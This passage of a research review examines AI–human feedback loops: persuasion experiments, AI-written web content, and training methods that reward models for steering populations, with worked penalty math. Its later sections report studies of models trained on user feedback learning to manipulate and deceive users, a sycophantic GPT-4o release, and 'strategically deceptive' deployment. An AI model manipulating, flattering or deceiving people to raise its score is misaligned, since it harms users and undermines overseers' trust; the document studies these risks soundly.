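A chatbot that argues for a policy can change opinion considerably, but such conversations are rare in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both the change in opinion and how often such conversations occur. They built their own chatbot, let registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. In one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's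 view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and about 21 with the open conversation.

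The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. This only partly explains why it had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Even among people who received the covert argument at least once, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

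These results concern a hidden instruction about one topic, but performative influence can occur without any instruction and can affect any question people ask a model. The experiment also did not test the rest of the loop, because nobody trained a new chatbot on what the participants wrote.

When people do discuss a policy with an AI system, it is more persuasive than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders argue for British policy positions in text chats, after which people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The models moved agreement 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, but matched coached debaters when the models were limited to human writing speed and message length. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a model's errors could spread just as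 easily.

Much training data records what people do, so effects on behavior matter too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions. In one of its experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI model raised the average charity donation by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus.

### What remains when exposure ends

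Several research teams questioned people again after a persuasive conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did so one month after a chat with GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people after 5 to 10 months. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested the moral judgments of about 50 people.

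| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | UK politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

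The topics and models differ, so the rows are not points on a single curve, and the study of moral judgments is small. But in the longest follow-up, opinion largely returned to where it was, with the effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

People's views in these studies moved back toward their baseline over time. In the running example, a report of 80% raises support by 8 points. If 14% of that rise remained after ten months, it would be about 1 point. But people keep talking to a deployed model, so their exposure continues. Of these studies, only the eight-week experiment repeated the exposure over a long period, and its weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

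The results also give a rough estimate of the influence strength a. If people start at 50 on the 100-point scale and a chatbot that argues for a policy is treated as reporting 100, a shift of 12.9 points corresponds to a = 0.26. The covert chatbot shifted opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so a would be about 0.02 if a typical person started 3 points from the position it argued for. The optimal report in the running example would then be 65% with a = 0.26 and 60.2% with a = 0.02, instead of 80%. The conversion is crude, because arguing for a view is different from reporting how many people hold it. Still, both values are below the standard 0.4, and far below the two-thirds needed for a second stable point in the S-shaped example.

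### Feeds and writing assistants

A social media feed algorithm can influence its users' political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, with a main sample of 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching had no significant effect on which party people supported or on their hostility toward the other side.

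Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people follow. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People keep following such accounts after they leave the algorithmic feed, so they continue to see the posts.

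This suggests a lasting effect but does not measure one directly, because the two comparisons involve different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from those who kept the default, and seven weeks may be too short to undo years of exposure. A direct test would be to turn the algorithm on and later off for the same users.

The X experiment covers one more step of the feedback loop than the chatbot studies, because a new follow is both a change in behavior and a record that the platform can use for later recommendations. But the experiment did not examine whether those records changed X's next algorithm.

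Writing assistants can also change both people's attitudes and the data they produce. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* had people write about public issues while an assistant suggested biased completions. In a survey after the task, their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Text written this way can contain the assistant's suggestions, so the data may keep the assistant's influence even if the writer's opinion later returns to normal. The experiments did not include training a new assistant on these texts.

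### Changes in language and ideas

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, measured how often features typical of language models' writing appeared on English-language web pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes and words such as "delve" and "pivotal" became about twice as frequent. The words had doubled in frequency by early 2024 and then leveled off, whereas em dashes became more common only from 2025. The timing may differ because successive models write differently.

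Such counts cannot show that people have changed how they write, because a model may have written the page. Speech is better evidence because people talking without a script cannot paste in a model's words. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found a sudden increase in unscripted speech of words ChatGPT tends to use, less than two years after the chatbot came out. Speakers may have picked up these words from other people instead of from a chatbot, and using them does not mean that they have adopted a chatbot's opinions.

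The evidence about ideas comes mainly from whole websites. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new English-language sites each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and measured how similar their content was. Sites that a detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another than the other sites were. Sites overall were also more alike in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). This correlation is weak evidence that AI text made sites more alike, because the web changed in many other ways as AI text increased.

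Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between AI text and uniformity of style, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. Both findings may be correct if writing is becoming more uniform in particular communities while the web as a whole remains varied.

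None of these measurements shows whether people are becoming more alike or whether models are writing more of the text while people's own ideas stay as varied as before. The two possibilities have different consequences for the loop. Researchers could begin to distinguish them by checking whether pages written without AI have also grown more similar.

### How much new data comes from AI

Estimates of the AI share of the web range from 10% to 35%, mostly because they count different things:

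| Study | Pages counted | AI-generated or AI-edited share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, by mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages online in August 2026 | About 24% |

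The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, because both figures include old pages and draw on the same web archive. Language coverage cannot be the reason, since Visokay and colleagues find more AI text on English pages than on others. But they correct for AI detectors' mistakes, whereas the Pew figure is the share of pages that one detector flagged. They also leave out very short pages. By their estimate, the AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

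AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. A developer who prefers well-connected sites would collect less AI text than one who samples pages at random.

In Hardt's model of retraining, described earlier, if 24% of each training set came from the latest AI model and the rest from people it had not influenced, each round would reduce the AI model's error to 24% of its previous value. If the people instead gave the AI model's view a weight of 0.4, the figure would be 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.4, or 54%. The error would still shrink quickly, but most of the remaining error would come from the AI model's influence on people rather than from the AI text itself. Real training sets are more complicated because the AI text comes from many models and developers filter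 what they collect.

Developers also pay people to write and rate text, and some of those people use AI to do it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33 to 46% of crowd workers given the task of summarizing research abstracts used AI. A later study by the same group, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at about 30% in a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The responses written with AI were good but more alike than those written without it. These figures come from one kind of writing task soon after ChatGPT's release, so the share today could be very different.

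Estimates of how much text is AI-generated show that model output is available for later training, but not how much of it developers use or whether the people who published it had changed their minds.

### An AI trained on people's judgments

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied several connected steps of the feedback loop in laboratory experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one experiment, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers amplified this slight bias, answering "sad" about 65% of the time.

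New participants then did the same task with the classifier. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. The share of "sad" first answers rose from about 50% before they worked with the classifier to about 56% while they worked with it. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answers for the same faces, so they had picked up its bias rather than just copied it. Interacting with other people increased bias much less.

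In the experiment, a bias passed from people to a model and then to other people, in whom it was about twice as large as at the start. The researchers did not train another classifier on the second group's answers, so they did not test whether the bias would grow further or level off. The task also had little to do with political or moral opinion, and Qiu and colleagues object that such laboratory settings do not represent ordinary use.

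A model trained on people's judgments does not necessarily strengthen their biases. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction with generative artificial intelligence*, participants chose personality traits for men and women after seeing an AI system's suggestions. Suggestions that matched gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, while suggestions that went against them reversed the bias. The researchers set the direction of the suggestions, so the study tests only the model's effect on people.

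### Chat logs before and after model updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations in which 167,062 people used OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from broad categories to specific ideas. Their main measure of diversity is high if two randomly chosen concepts usually have only a very broad category in common. They concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

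If people and models influence each other, they reasoned, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a new model version arrives that has learned from more recent human data. The second test looks for an abrupt change of slope on the date of the update, because most other influences on users change gradually. The results for value-laden concepts were mixed:

| Test | Result |
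|---|---|
| Trend over time among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time among GPT-3.5 Turbo users | Diversity rose |
| Slope at three model updates | Turned downward each time |
| Effect of updates on individual heavy users, six estimates | All negative, two statistically significant |

The six estimates in the last row, some of which cover all concepts, come from the most active 1% of users. They account for differences between users, which guards against the possibility that an update simply attracted different people. The estimate for the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The downward turn at the last update of GPT-3.5 Turbo also depended on the measure of diversity, and one alternative measure showed the opposite.

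Even a clear downturn at every update would leave the cause uncertain. A new version can differ in its abilities, its style and the tasks it refuses, and any of these might change what users write about. The study offers no way to separate these effects from the effects of training on opinions that an earlier model had influenced. It is also unknown whether OpenAI trained on these users' messages; Qiu and colleagues assume only that the messages resemble those of ChatGPT users in general. The messages also reveal users' interests and tasks more directly than their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

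### What would prove a closed loop?

A convincing experiment would randomize what the first model tells people and track how that affects the models trained afterward. Suppose a provider randomly divided its users into two groups and had the model tell one group that 60% of people hold a view and the other that 80% do. It would then train a successor on each group's data and give it to that group. If the successors differed in the same direction as the original figures, the first model would have influenced them through people. If the successors then made the groups' opinions differ by more than a shared successor would, they would have influenced people in turn, completing the feedback loop.

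The provider would have to train the successors only on what users wrote or chose. Otherwise, a successor could copy its predecessor's answers from the chat logs even if no user had changed their mind. The provider would also have to check for answers that users had pasted in from a chatbot.

The effect would be hard to detect if influence were weak, because it passes through people twice. In the running example, the first reports differ by 20 points, the resulting opinions by 20·a points, and the opinions after the second reports by 20·a² points. With a = 0.4, the final difference is 3.2 points, and a survey of about 3,600 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a = 0.1, the difference is 0.2 points, and the survey would need about 940,000 people in each group for the same chance.

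Independent researchers can randomize what people see, but they cannot retrain a commercial model. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026) built a browser extension that changes users' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed it between July and September 2024, 5,294 still had it the following January. An extension like this could test the effects of months of exposure, although losing so many participants would make the results harder to interpret.

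No published study appears to have completed the whole experiment for public opinion. The large providers have enough users and control the training, and many already test new versions on random groups. But if they train one successor on pooled data from all the groups, as may happen in an ordinary product test, every group receives the same new model and comparing the groups can no longer reveal the feedback loop.

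## Which training methods lead a model to steer the population?

A training method steers the population if it rewards a model for changing people in ways that improve the model's score. Product tests on random groups of users can provide this reward as well as measure a model's influence. If a company keeps whichever version gets the best results, it may choose a version because of how it changes people. Ordinary retraining gives no such advantage to models that change people, because it fits the next model to data that already exist. It follows the population, even when the population is changing in response to the model.

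### Scoring a model on the people it has influenced

In the running example, raising the report affects the loss in two ways. If support stayed fixed, the loss would change at a rate of 2(m − p), which is positive when the report is above actual support. But the report also moves support, which changes the loss at a rate of −2a·m. A negative total means that a slightly higher report would lower the loss:

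| Report | Effect with support fixed | Effect through changed support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 70% | 0.12 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 80% | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.36 | −0.32 | 0.04 |

Retraining ignores the effect through changed support, so it settles at 60%. A learner that includes it settles at the optimal report of 80%.

An influence-aware learner is a training process that accounts for how its choice of model will change the population. It therefore needs an estimate of how people would respond to other models. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates this response from a record of earlier models and the data that followed each one. If a one-point rise in the report raises support by 0.2 points at first, and half of any shift carries over to the next round, the long-run effect is 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 points.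 The method uses this long-run figure to choose the next model without waiting for the population to settle.

A company can reach the same point by trial and error, without estimating its influence on opinion or even knowing that it has any. Suppose it reports 60% support in one town and 65% in a similar town, waits for people to respond, and keeps the report with the lower loss. The losses are 0.240 and 0.2365, so it keeps 65%. Further tests in steps of 5 points take it to 80%, where it stops because 85% gives a higher loss.

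If the company had scored the first two reports on a single survey from before their release, the report of 60% would have won. The tests reward steering only because the company scores each report on the people who heard it. Pretraining a language model on a fixed body of text does not reward steering, since the text cannot change in response to the model.

Training on user interactions can also make a model follow its users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained small language models to match users' preferred writing styles. When the preferences changed, the models quickly reversed what they had learned. But the experiment set the preferences, so the models could not influence them.

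### How much can a company gain by steering?

The gain depends on how far the company can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = the maximum, over all models f the firm could deploy, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is the data that person would produce if the firm deployed f, and dist measures the difference between the two. In the running example, a company that now reports 60% could move opinion furthest by reporting 0%, which would reduce support to 36%. If each person who changes their answer counts as a distance of 1, the company's performative power is 0.24.

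Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can lower the loss by at most 4·L·P compared with ordinary training, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Every population the firm can produce is within P of the current one, so any two are at most 2P apart, and moving a model from one to another changes its loss by at most 2·L·P. On the data used for ordinary training, the ordinary model does at least as well as the optimal one. When each model is instead scored on the population it produces, each loss changes by at most 2·L·P, so the optimal model's loss can be lower by at most 4·L·P.

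The bound can be very loose. In the running example it is 0.96, while the actual gain is 0.008. The actual gain is a²b²/(1 − 2a), which falls rapidly as influence weakens. At a = 0.02, the rough estimate for the covert chatbot in the eight-week persuasion experiment, the gain is only 0.000004. A product test would need about 9 billion people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A company that cares only about accuracy would then have almost no reason to steer. A company that cares about revenue could have more reason, because a small change in behavior may be worth a lot of money.

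Competition can also weaken the incentive. Suppose several companies each reach an equal share of the public and try to predict the opinion of the whole public. In the running example, each of two companies would report 65%, and each of ten would report 60.7%, compared with 80% for a monopoly. Hardt and colleagues prove that with many firms, the outcome approaches a stable point, whereas firms that collude choose the monopoly's optimum. Competition weakens the incentive only if every firm is scored on the whole population. A chatbot company that scores its model only on its own users would still be judging it by people the company has influenced, however many competitors it has.

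Personalization tends to increase performative power, because the firm can choose the most effective action for each person. By measuring the effect of any single action, outsiders can find a lower limit on this power without knowing the firm's algorithm. For example, researchers can measure how much swapping the top two search results changes what people click. One open conversation with a chatbot shifted support for a basic income payment by about 21 percentage points, so a company that could hold such conversations with everyone would have a performative power of roughly 0.21 or more on that question.

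The company gains more from steering if it can show people one model and use another. In the running example, it could publicly report 100%, which raises support to 76%, and privately predict 76%. Its loss would be 0.182, compared with 0.232 for the best single report, because it no longer has to trade accuracy for influence. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that separating the two models can reduce an institution's loss. It also finds that institutions' concern about their reputation or about losing users is not enough to protect people from such deception.

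### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

People who are paid for accurate forecasts also have an incentive to steer. The usual scoring rules reliably reward honesty only when a forecast cannot affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such effect, and that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

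Under the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error of the forecast with the highest expected score is at most the strength of influence times the forecast's distance from an even split. The running example reaches this limit. Its forecast of 80% is 30 points from an even split, and its error is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. It would usually be a coincidence for an honest forecast to have the highest expected score, because a small change in the forecast would have to leave that score unchanged, even after counting the forecast's influence on the outcome.

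The special scoring rule that keeps yes-or-no forecasts close to honest has to reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. They prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has such extreme differences in reward.

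A scoring rule that ensures accuracy can still reward a forecaster for choosing which accurate forecast comes true. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, and the special rule favors one or the other depending on its design. The forecaster's reward could therefore depend on whether the bank fails. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds audits to a simpler model and constructs rules that discourage manipulation in that model.

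### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

A developer can choose a training method that ignores a model's influence on the population, then undo that choice by selecting among the trained models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the learner would act on it given enough training and capacity. They designed two simple tests in which a learner could do better later by doing worse now.

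In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is exactly zero in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error and makes the next round easier to predict. In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round, so an agent trained only on its current reward should defect.

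Ordinary training almost never led learners to sacrifice current performance for later gains. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When there were many learners, they often made this sacrifice, although the measure of performance had not changed. This happened because the outer loop copied learners whose earlier sacrifices had already improved their performance.

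The effect sometimes appeared even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon was not the only cause. This is probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to have a good score when selection takes place. One learning method without any outer loop also produced agents that cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, so setting a learner to ignore the future does not always prevent the effect.

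They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased users' interest in similar ones and affected who kept using the service. Over 20 runs, the outer loop improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed users' interests faster and more. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60%. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it tested only whether selection increases that change. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own sacrifices, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

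### Chatbots and user feedback

A user may rate a chatbot's answer highly because it matches what they already wanted or because it changed them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users and found examples of both. In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion a user's question implied, which is an extreme form of following.

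In another setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This is steering, because the model got better ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic, but argue that a model could find the few real users for whom it is realistic.

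Their therapy experiment supports this concern. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. Filtering the training data helped only partly. In a booking task, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

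Training on longer conversations (up to 10 steps) did not significantly increase harmful behavior, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on messages preferred by simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as false product claims or disinformation, increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models. Both exceptions were in social media posts, where disinformation fell for one model but rose for the other, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts in one version of the training. Real people preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of comparisons. The simulated audiences did not carry changed opinions into later rounds, so the study covers immediate persuasion rather than lasting influence.

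In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably made the problem worse.

User reactions also helped OpenAI choose which version of ChatGPT to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions and tested a handful on users. One stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway.

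This choice resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, although people made the final decision. It is evidence that selection can favor flattery, but not that the model had changed users' opinions or tastes. Users may have returned because they already liked praise. To find out, the company could have switched some users to a less flattering version and compared their reactions with those of people who had never used the flattering one.

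The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that repeated product tests act like natural selection, favoring models that keep users whether or not the models help them. It concedes that this pressure is weak because each test gives only a yes-or-no decision about one update. Five decisions were enough to find the optimal report in the running example, but that model has only one number to adjust. Five decisions can distinguish at most 32 outcomes, far too few to shape a language model in detail. Those decisions can still matter if earlier training on user ratings has produced versions that differ in how much they flatter people.

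Some undesirable chatbot behavior is associated with longer use. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A company that selected models for conversation length might therefore favor those that express romantic interest. But this is a correlation, and users who were already deeply involved may have prompted both the romance and the long conversations.

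Training a model on users' long-term satisfaction may reduce flattery but strengthen the reward for steering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Users may tire of empty praise, and measuring their satisfaction over a longer period would then lower the model's reward. But the model would also have more time to change what satisfies them.

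### Large shifts without an incentive to steer

Knowing whether a training method rewards steering is not enough to predict how far people will move. In the S-shaped example, where people respond more than proportionally to an apparent majority, ordinary retraining takes support from 60% to about 91%. The optimal report, about 96%, raises support to only about 92%, so almost all of the shift occurs without any incentive to steer. In the traffic example, an incentive to steer makes the shift slightly smaller.

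A model's predictions can be accurate even when the model has shifted the population. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes a stable model as one that shapes the data so that its predictions look optimal in hindsight.

Krueger and colleagues make a related distinction between removing an incentive to change people's preferences and adding an incentive to preserve them. A model with neither incentive may still change preferences as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues often favor having neither incentive over adding one to preserve preferences, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

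## What does a penalty on distribution shift do to the equilibria?

A developer who wants to keep a model from changing opinion can add a shift penalty to the training objective, a term that grows with the distance between the population and a baseline. In the running example, the penalty can be λ(p − b)², where λ sets its strength and b is the baseline, the 60% who would hold the view without the model.

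A shift penalty affects the result only if the training process can lower the penalty by choosing a different model, which an influence-aware learner can do but ordinary retraining cannot. Developers can also penalize changes in the model itself. A proximal penalty applies when the model differs from the one deployed just before it, and an output penalty applies when the model moves away from a fixed reference. Both are easier to compute than a shift penalty because the developer doesn't need to know how people will respond.

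### Ordinary retraining with a shift penalty

Suppose a report of 80% has raised support to 68%, and the developer fits the next report m′ to a survey taken afterward. With a shift penalty, the training objective is

(m′ − 0.18)² + (1/4 − 0.18²) + λ(0.18 − 0.1)².

Only the first term contains m′. The penalty adds 0.0064λ to the score of every report, so the best report is 68% for any λ. Retraining then continues toward 60% as it would without the penalty. In the S-shaped example, retraining from a first report of 60% still takes support to 91%. This is an instance of Miller and colleagues' result about costs that depend only on what people do.

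The penalty raises the recorded loss when opinion has moved, so it can alert developers to the change. But a developer who sees the penalty in the training code could wrongly conclude that it keeps opinion from moving.

The penalty affects the outcome if an outer loop selects models by their total score after people have responded. The company that tested reports in different towns in steps of 5 points reached 80% without a penalty. If it adds the penalty to each town's loss, it stops at 70% with λ = 1 and at 65% with λ = 5. If λ is above 8.75, it stays at 60%, because the first step to 65% would add more penalty than it takes off the loss.

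Some other social penalties do work in ordinary retraining, because they depend on the new model as well as the data. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies groups of users who leave a service if its predictions serve them badly. It adds a penalty based on the square of each group's average loss. A different model would give the groups different losses even on the same data, so this penalty changes which model training selects. In the paper's simulations, the penalty left the smaller group with a larger share of users at the stable point.

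Such penalties can also prevent retraining from settling. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, members of two groups have the values 1 and −1, and a higher prediction increases the first group's share. If the developer uses a standard robust method that trains on the least favorable mix of groups close to the current one, the prediction alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. With their own penalty, retraining settles if the population's sensitivity is low enough, but a stronger penalty requires a lower sensitivity.

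### An influence-aware learner with a shift penalty

In the running example, the shift p − b equals a(m − b), so an influence-aware learner minimizes

(1 − 2a)·m² − 2·(1 − a)·b·m + 1/4 + λ·a²·(m − b)².

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the remaining shift:

p − b = a²b/(1 − 2a + λa²).

With the standard values a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the results are:

| λ | Report | Support | Error of the report | Loss, excluding the penalty |
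|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 0.2320 |
| 1 | 71.1% | 64.4% | 6.7 points | 0.2336 |
| 5 | 64% | 61.6% | 2.4 points | 0.2371 |
| 20 | 61.2% | 60.5% | 0.7 points | 0.2391 |

The penalty also makes the report more accurate here, since exaggeration lowers the loss only by moving opinion. The owner's loss rises slightly, approaching the stable model's 0.240 as λ grows.

Support does not return to 60% at any finite λ. Raising the report from 60% by a small amount d lowers the loss by about 0.08d but adds only 0.16λd² to the penalty. However large λ is, a small enough d lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

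A penalty on the absolute shift, λ|p − b|, would remove the shift completely. This penalty grows by 0.4λd, so any λ of at least 0.2 keeps the report at exactly 60%. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, always leaves some shift, because the divergence is close to 2.1 times the squared shift for small shifts from 60%.

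A stronger penalty is necessary when the model has more influence. If a is above 1/2, so that the best report without a penalty is at an extreme, the penalized objective curves upward only if

λ > (2a − 1)/a².

At a = 0.6, this threshold is 0.56. With an evenly split baseline, the best report jumps from either 0% or 100% below the threshold to 50% above it. With a baseline of 60%, the best report stays at 100% until λ reaches about 0.97, because the lowest point of the curve still lies beyond 100% when λ first crosses the threshold. At λ = 1 the best report is 97.5%, which raises support to 82.5%, and at λ = 5 it is 63.8%, which raises support to 62.3%.

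The change can also be abrupt when the response is nonlinear. In the S-shaped example, the optimal unpenalized report raises support to about 92%. A penalty with λ = 1 has almost no effect, but λ = 2 reduces support to 68%, and λ = 5 reduces it to 62%. The loss is low near unanimity, so a penalty substantially lowers support only if it outweighs that advantage. A developer who tried a weak penalty and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that penalties do not work.

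The penalized reports in this example are inaccurate. At λ = 5, the learner reports 56% while actual support is 62%. No report near the baseline is accurate, because even a report of 60% raises support to 67%. The learner therefore limits the rise by reporting less support than there is.

When forecasts are self-negating, a shift penalty can conflict directly with accuracy. Tsoy and colleagues show that, in their model, no self-negating forecast can be both accurate and free of shift unless the baseline is an even split. In the traffic example, a penalty with λ = 5 lowers the optimal forecast for road A from 53.3% to 49.2%, and the share of the time it is actually quieter rises from 54.7% to 56.3%. That share is closer to its baseline of 60%, but the forecast now favors the other road, though road A is still quieter more often.

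### When engagement outweighs the penalty

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) examines how strong the penalties must be when a platform seeks engagement instead of accuracy. In the model, each user's opinion moves toward their contacts' opinions, their own inner belief and the content the platform recommends. The platform knows these dynamics and chooses recommendations that minimize its total loss over time.

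The platform's stage cost, which is its cost at each moment, falls with engagement. Engagement is measured as the user's opinion multiplied by the position of the recommended content, so it is greatest when both are extreme and on the same side. The cost rises with polarization, measured by how extreme opinions are, and with deviation from the equilibrium that opinions would reach without recommendations. The deviation term is a shift penalty in the sense used here. Strong recommendations (effort) and content far from the user's current opinion (mismatch) also raise the cost.

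The arithmetic is short for one user and one topic. Let x be the user's opinion, which would be 0 without recommendations, and u the position of the recommended content. Give engagement a weight of 2, effort and mismatch a weight of 1 each, and deviation and polarization the weights D and P. The stage cost is then

−2xu + u² + (u − x)² + (D + P)·x² = 2·(u − x)² + (D + P − 1)·x².

The platform can make the first term on the right zero by recommending exactly what the user already believes. The effect of the remaining terms depends on whether D + P is above 1. If it is, the stage cost is positive definite, meaning it is above zero unless the opinion and the recommendation are both zero. The platform then has no reason to keep opinion away from the baseline. If D + P is below 1, a more extreme opinion lowers the cost because the reward for engagement is larger than the penalties.

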